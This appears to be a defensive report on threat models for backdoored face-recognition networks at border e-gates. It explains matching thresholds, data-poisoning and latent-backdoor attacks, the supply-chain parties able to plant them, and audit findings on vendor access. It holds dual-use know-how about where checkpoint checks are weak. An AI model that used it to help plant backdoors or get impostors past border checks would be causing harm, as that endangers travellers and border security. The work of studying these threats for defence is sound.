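# Threat Models for Backdoored Face Recognition at Border and Security Checkpoints

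## How a border gate recognises a face, and what a backdoor is

Automated border gates, or e-gates, are barriers at airports, ports and land crossings that check a traveller's identity by comparing a live image of the face with a stored photograph. A face recogniser makes the comparison. The term here covers all the programs that together turn a camera image into a match or non-match decision. Several of these programs are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of face images instead of writing rules for them. A trained network is a file of millions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read source code. Border agencies usually buy trained networks from outside suppliers.

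A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker deliberately puts into a model and that appears only under a condition they chose. A gate with a backdoored model works normally for nearly everybody, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. A threat model is a written description of who might plant a backdoor, what they want, what they can access, and which of the defender's checks they would have to get past. Writing or judging a threat model for a border gate is easier if you know what happens in the few seconds between a traveller laying down a passport and the barrier opening.

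### One traveller at a gate

At a gate where she has to stop, a traveller puts her electronic passport on a reader, which scans the printed data page and then the chip. The chip holds a copy of her passport photo, digitally signed by the issuing state, so the gate can detect any change made to the photo since the passport was issued. A camera then takes her picture, and the gate compares it with the photo from the chip, which is called the reference photo.

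*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) gives a good description of the steps below. It is a survey with experiments by researchers at the French company Thales and the research institute Inria, and its title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in computer security. A detector network finds the face in the picture and marks a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step uses those landmarks to bring the face into a standard position, which corrects for a tilted head. A separate network, the spoof detector, then scores whether a live person is in front of the camera or a printed photo, a screen or a mask.

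If the face passes, it goes to the feature extractor, a neural network that turns a face image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network is built so that embeddings of the same person lie close together. In the system that Le Roux and colleagues assembled, the extractor turns a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. The same extractor computes an embedding of the reference photo. The system then calculates the similarity of the two embeddings and treats the faces as the same person if it is above a cut-off called the threshold.

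If the match score is above the threshold and the document and database checks find no problem, the gate opens. If the score is below the threshold, an officer steps in. Under *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens* (2025), the U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) regulation behind the current American programme, someone reviews the travel document by hand after a failed match. On entry, an officer can also ask for fingerprints, and every inspection booth has a reader for them. The US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG, 2022) reported that CBP had removed officers' ability to override a face mismatch for travellers aged 14 and over, and that these travellers must now go to a second inspection.

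All of these fallbacks begin with a failed match, so a wrong match triggers none of them. In the American process, an officer still decides whether to admit a traveller who has matched, but at an unattended gate the comparison may be the only check that the traveller is the person in the passport. In most of the research literature, the attacker is trying to cause a wrong match.

### Similarity, thresholds and the two errors

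The usual measure of closeness between embeddings is cosine similarity. Think of each embedding as an arrow from the origin. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

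In a simplified example with two numbers per face, suppose the live image gives (1, 0) and the passport photo gives (0.72, 0.69). Both arrows have a length of almost exactly 1, so the similarity is 1 × 0.72 + 0 × 0.69, or 0.72. With a threshold of 0.40, that is a match. The arrows are about 44 degrees apart, and the threshold allows up to about 66. If a stranger's image scored 0.05 against the same passport photo, the arrows would be about 87 degrees apart and the stranger would fail.

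Real scores follow much the same pattern. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) tested EdgeFace, a compact extractor chosen to resemble what border equipment can realistically run, on two public sets of real photographs. Two images of the same person had an average similarity of 0.876 in a set of frontal portraits taken under controlled conditions, and 0.692 in a set of uncontrolled snapshots. Images of different people averaged 0.015 in both sets, which corresponds to nearly a right angle.

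Even with averages that far apart, choosing a threshold is difficult because the network occasionally gives two strangers a high similarity score or two photos of the same person a low one. Two rates measure the resulting errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects. For a given model and set of photos, raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so either rate means little without the other.

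European rules do state the two error rates as a pair. Apila reports that the central matching service of the EU's Entry/Exit System has to keep false non-matches under 1% at a false match rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Older guidelines for automated gates were looser, at under 5% and 0.1%. The rules do not specify how a member state should find the threshold that delivers these rates on its own equipment, and Apila's results suggest that the method matters a good deal. He set thresholds for the same extractor on two collections of computer-generated faces, aiming for 0.05% false matches on each, and got 0.518 from one and 0.663 from the other. On the controlled real portraits, the lower threshold rejected practically no genuine pairs and let through about 0.0005% of strangers, a hundredth of the intended rate. The higher one rejected 0.66% of genuine pairs. A threshold therefore has to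 be chosen for a particular combination of model, camera and population, and a bad choice, whether accidental or deliberate, changes the gate's security without any change to the model.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) publishes a less complete figure, a match rate above 98% in its traveller screening. Up to two in a hundred genuine travellers may therefore fail to match (a false non-match), so failed matches are routine and don't indicate an attack. The figure doesn't show how often the system matches a traveller to the wrong person.

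These rates also give a baseline for judging a backdoor. At a false match rate of 0.05%, an impostor carrying a random stranger's passport gets through about once in 2,000 tries, though an impostor who borrows the passport of someone who looks similar has better odds. A working backdoor would let the few people who know about it get through almost every time, without changing the measured false match rate.

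### One reference photo, or thousands

Everything so far concerns verification, or 1:1 comparison, in which the system compares a live face with one reference photo, such as the one in a passport chip. Many checkpoints instead use identification, or 1:N comparison, in which the system searches for a live face among many stored faces, such as those on a watchlist.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses both. Carriers send it passenger lists for flights and ships, so it knows in advance who is coming. According to CBP, its matching service collects photos of the expected passengers from passports, visas and earlier border crossings, turns them into embeddings (which the agency calls "templates"), and searches this gallery when each traveller faces the camera. The traveller doesn't need to present a document for this search. Pedestrians at land crossings aren't on a passenger list, so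 the agency compares the live face with the travel document, one to one, when possible.

The arithmetic changes with the size of the gallery. If the false match rate for a single comparison is *p*, and a search makes *N* comparisons with strangers, then the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

as long as the comparisons are independent. (They are not quite: relatives resemble each other, and networks confuse people within some groups more than others.) Take *p* as one in 10,000. A gallery of 300 strangers, roughly one full aircraft, gives a chance of about 3%. A gallery of 10,000 gives 63%. To bring a search of 10,000 faces back down to a one-in-10,000 risk, the rate for a single comparison would have to fall to about one in 100 million.

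False matches are less of a problem in a passenger gallery than the formula suggests, because the traveller's own photo is normally in it and should outscore any stranger's. They are more of a problem with a watchlist, because nearly everyone who walks past is absent from the list and any match on them is a false alarm. A match at the passport check lets the traveller through, while a match on a watchlist stops her. An attacker who wants to pass both therefore needs a false match at the first and a missed match at the second. "Fooling face recognition" could refer to either error, so a threat model needs to specify which one it covers.

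### People the model has never seen

A border system must compare the faces of people who were not in its training data, which researchers call open-set recognition. Closed-set recognition covers only people seen in training, because the network has one output for each of them and picks the likeliest. That can work for a small office with a fixed staff, but not at a border, where no one could retrain the network for every new traveller. Passport offices issue new documents every day, and most arrivals are new to the system.

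Embeddings let a face recognition system compare people who were not in its training set. During training, the extractor processes many images of a fixed set of people, and the training procedure rewards it for placing images of the same person close together and images of different people apart by a margin. The extractor learns a general way of placing faces, which it can apply to new faces after delivery. The matcher then needs only the distance between two placements, and the system no longer uses the names of the people in the training set.

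Many published backdoor attacks do not fit this setting. In a closed-set system, an attacker can train the network to output "employee 12" whenever some pattern appears. An open-set extractor outputs only an embedding, so the attacker must get it close to the embedding of a reference photo that may not have existed when they tampered with the network. Le Roux and colleagues make this criticism of most earlier work on backdoors in face recognition, and add that it studies single components and ignores the chain around them. Their criticism is fair. If the people in an attack paper's test were also in the training data, the reported success does not carry over to a border gate without further evidence.

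### Where gates stand in late 2026

Automated gates are now common. The trade magazine Airport World reports that more than 2,100 have been added in the past five years, and that most of them still work as isolated control points rather than as part of a continuous journey through the airport.

In Europe the main development is the Entry/Exit System (EES), a database that replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short stays. It has been fully operational since 10 April 2026 at all EU external border crossing points except those of Cyprus and Ireland, according to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026). The system records a facial image and fingerprints and checks later crossings against them. Apila explains that an EU agency, eu-LISA, operates the central database and its matching service, while each member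 state runs its own local checks, including a comparison of the live face with the travel document before the traveller's first registration. One crossing can therefore depend on two face recognisers run by different authorities, and a threat model has to cover both.

The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) reported in August that the Entry/Exit System had recorded more than 160 million entries and exits since October 2025, with over 50,000 refusals. By late September the figures were 210 million and 70,000, according to Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026). The Bosnian headline mentions only entries, but the number probably includes exits too. The refusals are of every kind, so they can't be used to calculate a face-matching error rate. In *Entry/Exit System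 fully deployed across EU*, eu-LISA promises regular statistics, but its examples (entries, exits, overstays and system usage) don't include matching errors.

The system is under pressure to process travellers faster. In December, Cudahy's *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (2026) reported the travel industry's complaints about airport queues. The system's records also contain errors. Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) describes travellers who appeared to have overstayed because the system missed their exit. This is a fault in record-keeping, not face matching, but it shows that a wrong record remains after the traveller has left the gate.

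The United States has gone further in making the face the starting point of the check. Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a ‘bedrock’ of traveler identification, CBP official says* (2026) reports that since 26 December 2025 CBP has required biometric identity checks of all non-citizens entering or leaving by air, land or sea, while citizens may opt out and have an officer check them manually. In the October 2025 regulation, however, CBP expected to need three to five years to cover entry and exit at all commercial airports and seaports. Land crossings are further behind, and their vehicle screening and exit checks are still incomplete, according to McConvey's *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system* (2026).

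CBP runs a scheme called Enhanced Passenger Processing for arriving citizens. San Francisco International Airport's *Clearing Customs at SFO Just Got a Whole Lot Faster* (2026) describes how it works. A camera takes a photo automatically, and the system compares it with passport photos that CBP already holds, confirms identity and citizenship, runs law-enforcement checks and writes the travel record, all within seconds. CBP says the scheme has cut citizens' waiting times by 25% on average. Passenger Terminal Today's *CBP and Philadelphia International upgrade passenger processing for US nationals* reports that it had reached 15 US airports and six airports abroad where CBP inspects passengers before departure.

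The newest systems identify travellers as they walk, without asking them to stop. In June 2026 CBP confirmed trials at six airports for Global Entry, its programme for travellers it has vetted in advance, in which cameras identify members as they walk towards the officer. In *No more kiosks*, Cudahy (2026) describes going through one in San Francisco, where an officer called out his name and cleared him before he had noticed a camera. In September CBP sought walk-through comparison for 38 airport terminals, to replace portals where people stop and line up their faces (Kimery, 2026, *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*). It then tested walk-through recognition on people leaving by land (Kimery, 2026, *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*). In November Philadelphia became the first airport to deploy the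 new Global Entry arrival process (Falconer, 2026, *Philadelphia International Airport first to deploy U.S. CBP’s new Global Entry*).

A camera gets worse pictures of a person who is walking than of one who stands still and faces it. Apila's two photo sets give a rough idea of the effect on matching, with same-person similarity averaging 0.876 in controlled portraits and 0.692 in uncontrolled ones. An agency that wants to keep the queue moving then has to accept more failed matches, lower the threshold or buy a better extractor. Walk-through checkpoints are also closer to the "unconstrained" conditions that Le Roux and colleagues studied, so their findings are more relevant to borders than they would have been a few years ago.

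### Backdoors and triggers

Most backdoors in the research literature depend on a trigger: an object, pattern or expression whose presence in the image sets the backdoor off. Write *f* for the feature extractor, *t* for the threshold, *r* for the reference photo, *x* for a live image of someone else, and *T*(*x*) for the same image with the trigger in it. A backdoor for impersonation then has to meet two conditions at once:

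- on images without the trigger, *f* has about the same error rates as a clean extractor;
- on images with the trigger, cos(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *f*(*r*)) > *t*, although *x* and *r* show different people.

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, and the second makes it useful to the attacker. Researchers measure the second by the attack success rate, the share of attempts meeting the trigger condition that produce the attacker's intended result. An acceptance test on ordinary faces checks only the first condition, however many comparisons it includes.

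The formula describes a backdoor in the extractor, but someone could also plant one in the detector or the spoof detector, since both are neural networks too. The attacker's condition can be a particular person's identity instead of a visible trigger, in which case that person doesn't need to wear or do anything to activate the backdoor.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor during training. The least demanding method is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters part of the training data and nothing else. The network then learns both the legitimate task and the hidden one from the same examples. An attacker who controls the training or can edit the finished model has more options. Le Roux and colleagues observe that developers are more exposed when they outsource data collection or training, or start from a model that someone else has trained. All of these practices are common in face recognition.

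### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

Several different attacks look the same to a border officer, because in each case the wrong person matched. They differ in what the attacker had to tamper with, which determines where a defender should look.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | The model | At the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The model, before delivery or in an update | Corrupted | The attacker's condition produces a wrong result |
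| Adversarial example | The live image, using a pattern computed for the purpose | Honest | The pattern pushes the embedding to the wrong place |
| Presentation attack | What the camera has in front of it | Honest | A photo, screen or mask stands in for the passport's owner |
| Morphed passport photo | The reference photo, before the state issues the passport | Honest | One blended photo matches two people |
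| Ordinary software backdoor | The program code around the model | Honest, but bypassed | Hidden code skips or overrules the comparison |

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples because both can involve something odd on a person's face. An adversarial example exploits weaknesses that any trained network has by accident, so the attacker doesn't need to compromise the supplier. Le Roux and colleagues include one such attack in their study, a wearable mask that makes a clean extractor produce similar embeddings for everyone who wears it. An agency could catch someone wearing such a mask and find no backdoor in its model, because the attack doesn't need one. With a backdoor, someone has planted the weakness deliberately, and the attacker can choose a trigger that looks much less strange.

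Morphing blends two faces into one image that resembles both people. If a passport office accepts the blend, the chip carries a misleading photo with a valid signature. The match threshold then matters more than the network's integrity. Apila tested his thresholds against 2,175 blended images made from portraits of 102 people, counting how often a blend passed as one contributor or the other. He found that badly transferred thresholds left the system more vulnerable to these blends.

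An ordinary software backdoor, such as a secret command that opens the barrier, is written in code, so a reviewer with the source can in principle find the line responsible. In a neural network, the hidden behaviour is spread across the same internal numbers that produce everything else the network does. Even the small extractor in Apila's study has 3.65 million of these numbers, and larger ones in the same comparison have about 65 million. Signing and checksums help detect a model file that someone swaps on its way to the airport, but they can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed it.

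Attacks can also combine. A backdoor in the spoof detector, for instance, could let an otherwise crude printed photo pass as a live face.

### The four parts of a threat model

Each threat model here specifies the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and the defender's checks. The goal must be a specific outcome of a specific comparison, such as "a stranger passes verification against this passport" or "a listed person does not match the watchlist". Access covers everything the attacker can influence, from the training images to the finished model to what the camera sees. A company that labels photos has very different access from the company that trains the extractor. Knowledge is what the attacker can find out about the system. The important distinction is between query access, which only allows running a model on inputs, and weight access, which allows reading its internal numbers. This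 distinction applies to defenders too, and a buyer often has only query access.

Le Roux and colleagues study an attacker who wants to impersonate someone. They leave evasion, such as slipping past a watchlist, out of scope. In most of their attacks, the attacker can alter part of the training data for one network in the recognition chain. In their main scenario, the attacker also has an accomplice who enrols in the system while displaying the trigger, so that anyone who displays it later matches the accomplice.

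That last assumption is reasonable for an office building where staff register themselves. At a border, the reference photo normally comes from a passport office or an officer's camera, under rules about what may appear in it. A passport office that rejects photos with anything unusual on the face already provides a check against this particular attack, and the threat model should include that check alongside any test of the network.

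## Listing who could plant a backdoor and what access each has

The company that signs the contract is only one of several parties that shape a face recogniser before it reaches a gate. Different parties may collect the training photos, train each network, assemble the parts and later install updates. A threat model has to list them all and state what each can access. Research on the subject began with just two parties, a customer and a trainer, and many later threat models build on that pair.

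### A customer and a trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a hypothetical customer who wants a neural network but lacks the computers to train one. The customer chooses the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and how they process numbers) and sends it to a trainer. The trainer sends back the weights, the numbers learned in training.

The customer does not fully trust the trainer, so she keeps back some labelled images that he has never seen. She runs the finished network on them and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target:

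A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a∗

F is the architecture, Θ′ is the set of weights she received, D_valid is her private test set, and A is the share of those images that the network labels correctly. The target accuracy a∗ might come from the contract, her knowledge of the field, or a simpler network she trained herself.

A dishonest trainer returns tampered weights, Θᵃᵈᵛ, in place of the honest ones, Θ∗. He wants two things from them:

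- A(F_Θᵃᵈᵛ, D_valid) ≥ a∗;
- for every image x with P(x) = 1, argmax F_Θᵃᵈᵛ(x) = l(x) ≠ argmax F_Θ∗(x).

P(x) is 1 if image x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. "Argmax" gives the label the network rates as most likely, and l(x) is the label the attacker wants for that image. The tampered network must pass the customer's test, and when the trigger is present, it must output the attacker's label where an untampered network would output a different one. The previous section's two conditions for a border gate are these same conditions, rewritten for embeddings and a threshold.

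The trainer never sees the customer's validation set, D_valid, but this hardly limits him, since the customer will test on ordinary images. The fixed architecture prevents him from adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first. Gu and colleagues showed that he doesn't need one, because ordinary training can produce a single set of weights that does both jobs. A customer who checks that the file has the right layers in the right order will find nothing wrong.

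In a test on American road signs, a network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy, and three backdoored networks averaged between 87.1% and 90.2%. Each of the three classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs. A customer who required at least 89% accuracy would have rejected one of the backdoored networks and accepted the other two.

A border agency is usually in a weaker position than a customer who picks the model's architecture and receives its weights. That customer can at least inspect the weights and compare the model with a network of her own. An agency that buys a finished product may have only query access and the accuracy figure in a brochure.

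### Models that the customer adapts

Gu and colleagues also considered transfer learning, in which a customer downloads a trained network from a public collection and adapts it to a new task. The customer keeps most of the network as it is and retrains the last few layers on their own images, which takes far less data and computing than training from scratch. The attacker's two conditions are the same, but they now apply to the adapted network, which he has never seen.

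For this test, the researchers backdoored a network trained on American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on Swedish ones, as an unwitting customer might. On ordinary Swedish signs, the retrained network was 74.9% accurate, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean original. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. The backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form that let the attacker make the network err more often but not choose the error. That is of little use to someone who wants to match one particular passport, since random errors at a gate mostly produce failed matches.

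Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, tried to give the attacker that choice. They saw two obstacles. Retraining tends to destroy the link between trigger and label, and the attacker cannot target a person the published network does not yet recognise. They proposed a *latent backdoor*, which does nothing until the customer's own training completes it.

The published network is called the "teacher", and the version a customer adapts from it is the "student". A dishonest publisher picks a person who is not among the teacher's labels. He alters the teacher so that any image with the trigger produces, partway through the network, nearly the same internal numbers as that person's face. He makes this change in layers that customers normally leave alone. Searching the teacher's labels for a backdoor finds nothing, because the teacher has no label for that person. Later an honest customer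 adds her to a student and trains it on her photos. The student learns to link those internal numbers to her name, so it also gives her name to images with the trigger.

The publisher needs enough computing power to retrain the teacher, a few photos of the target, and a good guess about which layers customers will leave unchanged. The publisher doesn't need the customer's data or access to the customer's training process. In their main face experiment, Yao and colleagues adapted a network trained on about 2,600 people to recognise 65 others. The trigger worked every time, and an average of 92.4% of the time with only one photo of the target.

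The infected face recognition student scored 91.8% on ordinary images, against 97.4% for one with a clean teacher. The researchers describe infected students as about as accurate as clean ones, which overstates the result for faces. A customer with a clean student to compare would probably notice the gap, though few customers would have one. This objection is weaker for a more realistic test, in which the researchers took photos of politicians from a web search and trained the student on separate video frames of members of Congress. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the student's accuracy was 97.1%.

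Only one of the four defences tested worked with acceptable drawbacks. If the customer retrained any layer earlier than the one the attacker had used, the attack's success rate dropped to zero. But the customer doesn't know which layer that is, and retraining more of the network takes more data. With a fixed amount of data, retraining more layers lowered accuracy.

Border gates differ from this set-up, in which the student models were closed-set systems and the customer's training on the target's photos completed the backdoor. Enrolling a traveller at a border changes no weights, so that step has no exact counterpart there and the attack success rates do not apply to border gates. Tying a trigger to internal features instead of a name is close to what an attack on an open-set extractor would need, but Yao and colleagues did not test such an attack.

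The attacker can still be far removed from the victim. A vendor may start from a public model released years earlier, and its publisher may never have heard of the agency whose gates use a model derived from it.

An outsider can also alter a public model's file before the vendor downloads it. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of trained networks, and found that 22 of the 39 models listed had no checksum, the short code a user can recompute to confirm that a download is the file the publisher meant to share. Another model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 user comments on it mentioned this. They thought the owner had most likely replaced the file and forgotten to update the checksum, but tampering would have produced the same mismatch. The collection dates from an earlier period of the field, but a vendor should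 still be able to name the public models its product descends from and show that it checked the files.

### Poisoning the data or controlling the training

The main difference between the parties is whether they can change only the training data or the training itself. BadNets assumes an attacker with full control, who can add images, change the training settings, or write the weights by hand. A company that supplies photos can only add images, and it can't see what happens to them afterward.

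In some runs on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before a poisoned network would learn properly. A dishonest trainer can do that, but a data supplier has to hope that the trainer's usual settings suit the attack. The supplier also has no finished network to test, and may not know if the trainer has filtered out half the supplied images.

Until recently, these limits were a reason to leave data suppliers off the list for open-set extractors. The one earlier accomplice-type attack on modern extractors required altering both the data and the training procedure. Le Roux and colleagues then made the attack work with altered data alone on all five extractor designs they tried, with success rates of up to 100% when the extractor was tested on its own. Anyone who contributes a sizeable share of the face images therefore belongs on the list.

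The experiments also showed limits that a real supplier would face. Two of the poisoned extractors failed to learn the ordinary task, so any buyer would have sent them back. When the poisoned share of the data was small enough, the network did not learn the backdoor. A supplier who provides a tiny part of a large collection is therefore a less likely suspect than one who provides most of it.

An attacker who controls training is also limited. Le Roux and colleagues tried to build extractors that would let someone using a trigger match people who had enrolled normally, without an accomplice. Some attempts altered the images and also the training objective, which only a trainer could change. None succeeded more than 15.2% of the time when they tested the extractor by itself. A 15.2% false match rate would be terrible for a gate, but a traveller relying on it would usually end up in front of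 an officer.

### Six parties and what they can touch

The research papers are mostly about the photo supplier and the contracted trainer. The supplier delivers images with a name or number attached to each face. The trainer trains a network on them, keeps a copy, and can check both of the attacker's conditions on that copy before delivering the network. A publisher of pretrained models has the same technical powers as a trainer but knows much less about where the network will be used.

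A vendor's employee is a separate threat from the vendor itself. *Regula Sub-rosa* gives an employee responsible for training and an outside supplier of data as two examples of who could realistically plant an ordinary backdoor. In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026) describe such an employee in detail, in a fictional story about a mushroom identification app. The app's owner hires a contractor whose lead developer is the attacker. He learns the required accuracy at the start, collects the training images, builds an honest baseline, and then proposes "improvements". He also runs the evaluation before delivery. The client checks accuracy on clean images, finds that it meets the contract, and approves the model.

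The plot is invented, but it shows a weakness in relying on a vendor's own test report, which the attacker may have written. A background check on the company may not be enough either, because the developer in the story could act without his employer knowing. A lone employee does face obstacles that a dishonest company doesn't, since colleagues may review his work, retrain the network after he moves to another project, or ship a different version.

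The integrator is the firm that joins cameras, document readers and networks into a working gate. It can replace any network in the chain, and it knows details that a trainer would have to guess, such as which camera and threshold the gate uses. It may not have access to the weights of the networks it buys, which makes them difficult to retrain.

The people who maintain the gate have access to it after the acceptance test. They may be the vendor's technicians, subcontractors or the agency's own administrators. The customer in BadNets tests the model once, but a gate receives new versions for years, and a test of the first version is no evidence about later ones. An installer usually can't train a network on site, but he can install a file that someone else has prepared. Digital signatures make this harder, unless the installer also controls the keys.

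| Party | What it can change | What it knows about the gate | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The images and identity labels it delivers | Often only the trainer's name | Choose the training settings, test the finished network, or stop the trainer from discarding images |
| Contracted trainer | Data, training settings and weights | The task, the architecture and often the target accuracy | See the customer's private test images, or control later retraining |
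| Publisher of a pretrained model | Anything in the model before release | Possibly nothing, including who will use it | See or direct the customer's own training |
| Employee of the vendor | Whatever the job allows, up to the full powers of a trainer | Often as much as the vendor knows | Work openly, or guarantee that the tampered version ships |
| Integrator | The choice of networks, the cameras and the threshold | Nearly everything | Retrain a sealed network without weight access, or alter a passport photo that a state has signed |
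| Installer of updates or repairs | Files on the gate after acceptance | The exact version and settings in use | Train a new network on site |

The rows describe typical cases, and a real contract can divide the roles differently. One company may fill three or four rows and have the access listed in all of them. A single row can also cover several companies. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the detector, the spoof detector and the extractor may each come from a different specialist, so the list needs a separate entry for each network. Le Roux and colleagues consider an attack that needs two backdoored networks possible but harder, because the attacker would have to compromise two sources.

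Parties at the start of the supply chain have extensive control over the network but little information about its deployment. A publisher can rewrite every weight but can't know which gates will run the network, or whether a vendor's retraining has removed the tampering. An installer knows exactly which version runs at each gate but may lack the skill to build a backdoored network. The most dangerous party is a vendor that trains, installs and remotely maintains its own networks.

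### The planter and the traveller

Someone who never goes near a border can plant a backdoor for a traveller who knows nothing about neural networks. Most papers call both of them "the attacker", but a threat model should separate them because they take different risks, they leave different traces, and their cooperation can fail.

If the backdoor uses a visible trigger, the planter has to tell the traveller what to show the camera, and the traveller has to reproduce it well enough at the gate. If the backdoor is tied to a particular face, the planter needs photos of the traveller, or of the person the traveller wants to match, before training ends. The accomplice attack that Le Roux and colleagues study adds a third role, the insider who enrols.

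Both of them also need to know that the tampered model is running at the gate she plans to use. A data supplier or publisher has no obvious way to find out, and even a trainer may not hear that the agency has switched versions. Someone at the integrator or the agency would know, which is one reason a plot might need a second insider who never touches the model.

A trainer can also test the trigger on his own copy of the model as often as he likes, although he may have to guess at the camera and lighting. A data supplier has no copy, so the first real test would come when the traveller uses the trigger at the gate, where an officer would step in if it failed.

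A planter who shares a visible trigger also loses control over who uses it. In the BadNets definition, the network responds to every image that contains the trigger, whoever is in it. The planter could sell the trigger to many travellers, but each buyer could resell it or take it to the police. A backdoor tied to one person's face can't spread this way, so it is less profitable but probably safer for the planter.

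The person who plants a backdoor and the traveller who uses it leave evidence in different places. Any surviving traces of the planter are in training records, old versions of the data and delivery logs, while the traveller leaves a camera image and a record of a successful match. Investigators can do little with one kind of evidence without the other, so an agency that keeps gate images but can't identify which model version made each decision would struggle to reconstruct an attack.

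### Motive

The technical literature covers motive only briefly, and the scenarios it describes are not evidence about who attacks border systems. Dridi and colleagues suggest that their fictional developer might act for money, for politics or out of malice, but don't weigh these motives against each other. Yao and colleagues focus more on targets than motives. They describe one attacker who wants to enter a company's building and another who plants backdoors for several politicians in the hope that one of them will become president. Le Roux and colleagues mention that the attacker may hire the insider who enrols, which implies payment.

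At a border, attackers motivated by money would probably be smugglers and their clients, and a politically motivated attacker would probably be a state service that wants its officers to travel under other names. "Insider" often appears beside these two in lists of motives, but it describes access, and an insider may be working for either of the others or only for himself. A latent backdoor may wait months or years for a customer to complete it, which would suit a patient state service better than a smuggler whose client wants to leave soon. Such guesses are reasonable, but a threat model is better supported if it starts from access, which an agency can check, and uses motive only to judge how much effort an attacker might make.

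### What investigators have documented

In *BadNets*, *Regula Sub-rosa*, and the study by Le Roux and colleagues, the researchers made the backdoored networks themselves. Their experiments show that such attacks can work, but give no basis for estimating how often anyone attempts one against a working checkpoint, so a threat model should not include a figure for this. A lack of reported cases would be weak reassurance, because a successful use of a backdoor looks like an ordinary match in the gate's records.

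American inspectors have documented how loosely agencies have controlled access to checkpoint systems and their data. The most relevant case concerns the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. On 15 September 2026, the homeland security department's inspector general released a public summary of an audit of the TSA's face recognition (OIG-26-27). *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that the auditors found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data.

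According to Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), the vendor of the units that scan passengers' passports and driving licences at the checkpoint could access and extract images of these documents while troubleshooting the units and improving their software. TSA did not know when this happened. It had no policy on the practice, no log of data leaving the system, and no way to confirm that the vendor had deleted what it took. Bureaucracy Times is openly hostile to the programme, but Kimery's trade press article *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (2026) reports the same central finding. TSA accepted all three recommendations on vendor access, and one was still open when the Bureaucracy Times article was written.

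This finding concerns access to data and is not evidence that the vendor, or anyone else, tampered with a model. It belongs in a threat model because it is a real example of the last row of the table. The vendor reached the images during software work, and a supplier would replace a network during the same kind of work. An agency that has no record of what left its machines should ask whether it has a record of what was installed on them and who installed it.

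Stolen passport images could also help an attacker target a particular person. Yao and colleagues needed only a few photos of each target and found photos of politicians with a web search. Stolen images would add little for such public figures, but good photos of a private traveller may be much harder to find.

The same audit included covert tests of whether the checkpoint technology catches fraudulent documents and people of interest. The inspector general classified the details, so the public summary doesn't show how often an impostor gets through.

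Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020) reports an older case, in which CBP failed to protect 184,000 facial images of travellers before a breach in 2019. The images came from a trial at a Texas border crossing, and at least 19 of them later appeared on the dark web, according to The Star's *Privacy of biometric data in US govt agency’s hands in doubt* (2020). Neither article mentions any change to the face-matching software.

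Agency staff also belong on the list. In October, Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*, reported on a separate audit in which the inspector general found that TSA had not secured its privileged accounts, which can change systems. TSA did not review access to them each year or consistently close the accounts of people who had left. The inspector general had reported similar failings at CBP a month earlier. TSA has since started monthly reviews and is working on a faster way to remove access for people who leave, and CBP is making its own repairs. The auditors were concerned with attackers who disrupt operations or steal information. But if an account left open can also change the files on a gate, a former employee, or anyone with the password, has the same access as an installer.

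## Stating what the attacker gains at the checkpoint

An attacker who can tamper with a network still has to choose which error to cause. Every error at a checkpoint involves a camera image and a stored image. A threat model should specify both images, because the attacker usually controls only one.

### Which two images have to match

In the table below, s(x, y) is the similarity between the embeddings of images x and y, and t is the threshold. The letters a and b stand for live images of two people, r_a and r_b for their reference photos, and T(x) for a live image x with the trigger in it.

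| Goal | What the comparison must do | At a 1:1 gate | In a 1:N search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing as one chosen person | s(a, r_b) > t | Works with b's passport | Works if b is in the gallery and gives the best match |
| Anyone with the trigger passing as one enrolled person (all-to-one) | s(T(x), r) > t for every x and one r | Works with that person's passport | Works if that person is in the gallery |
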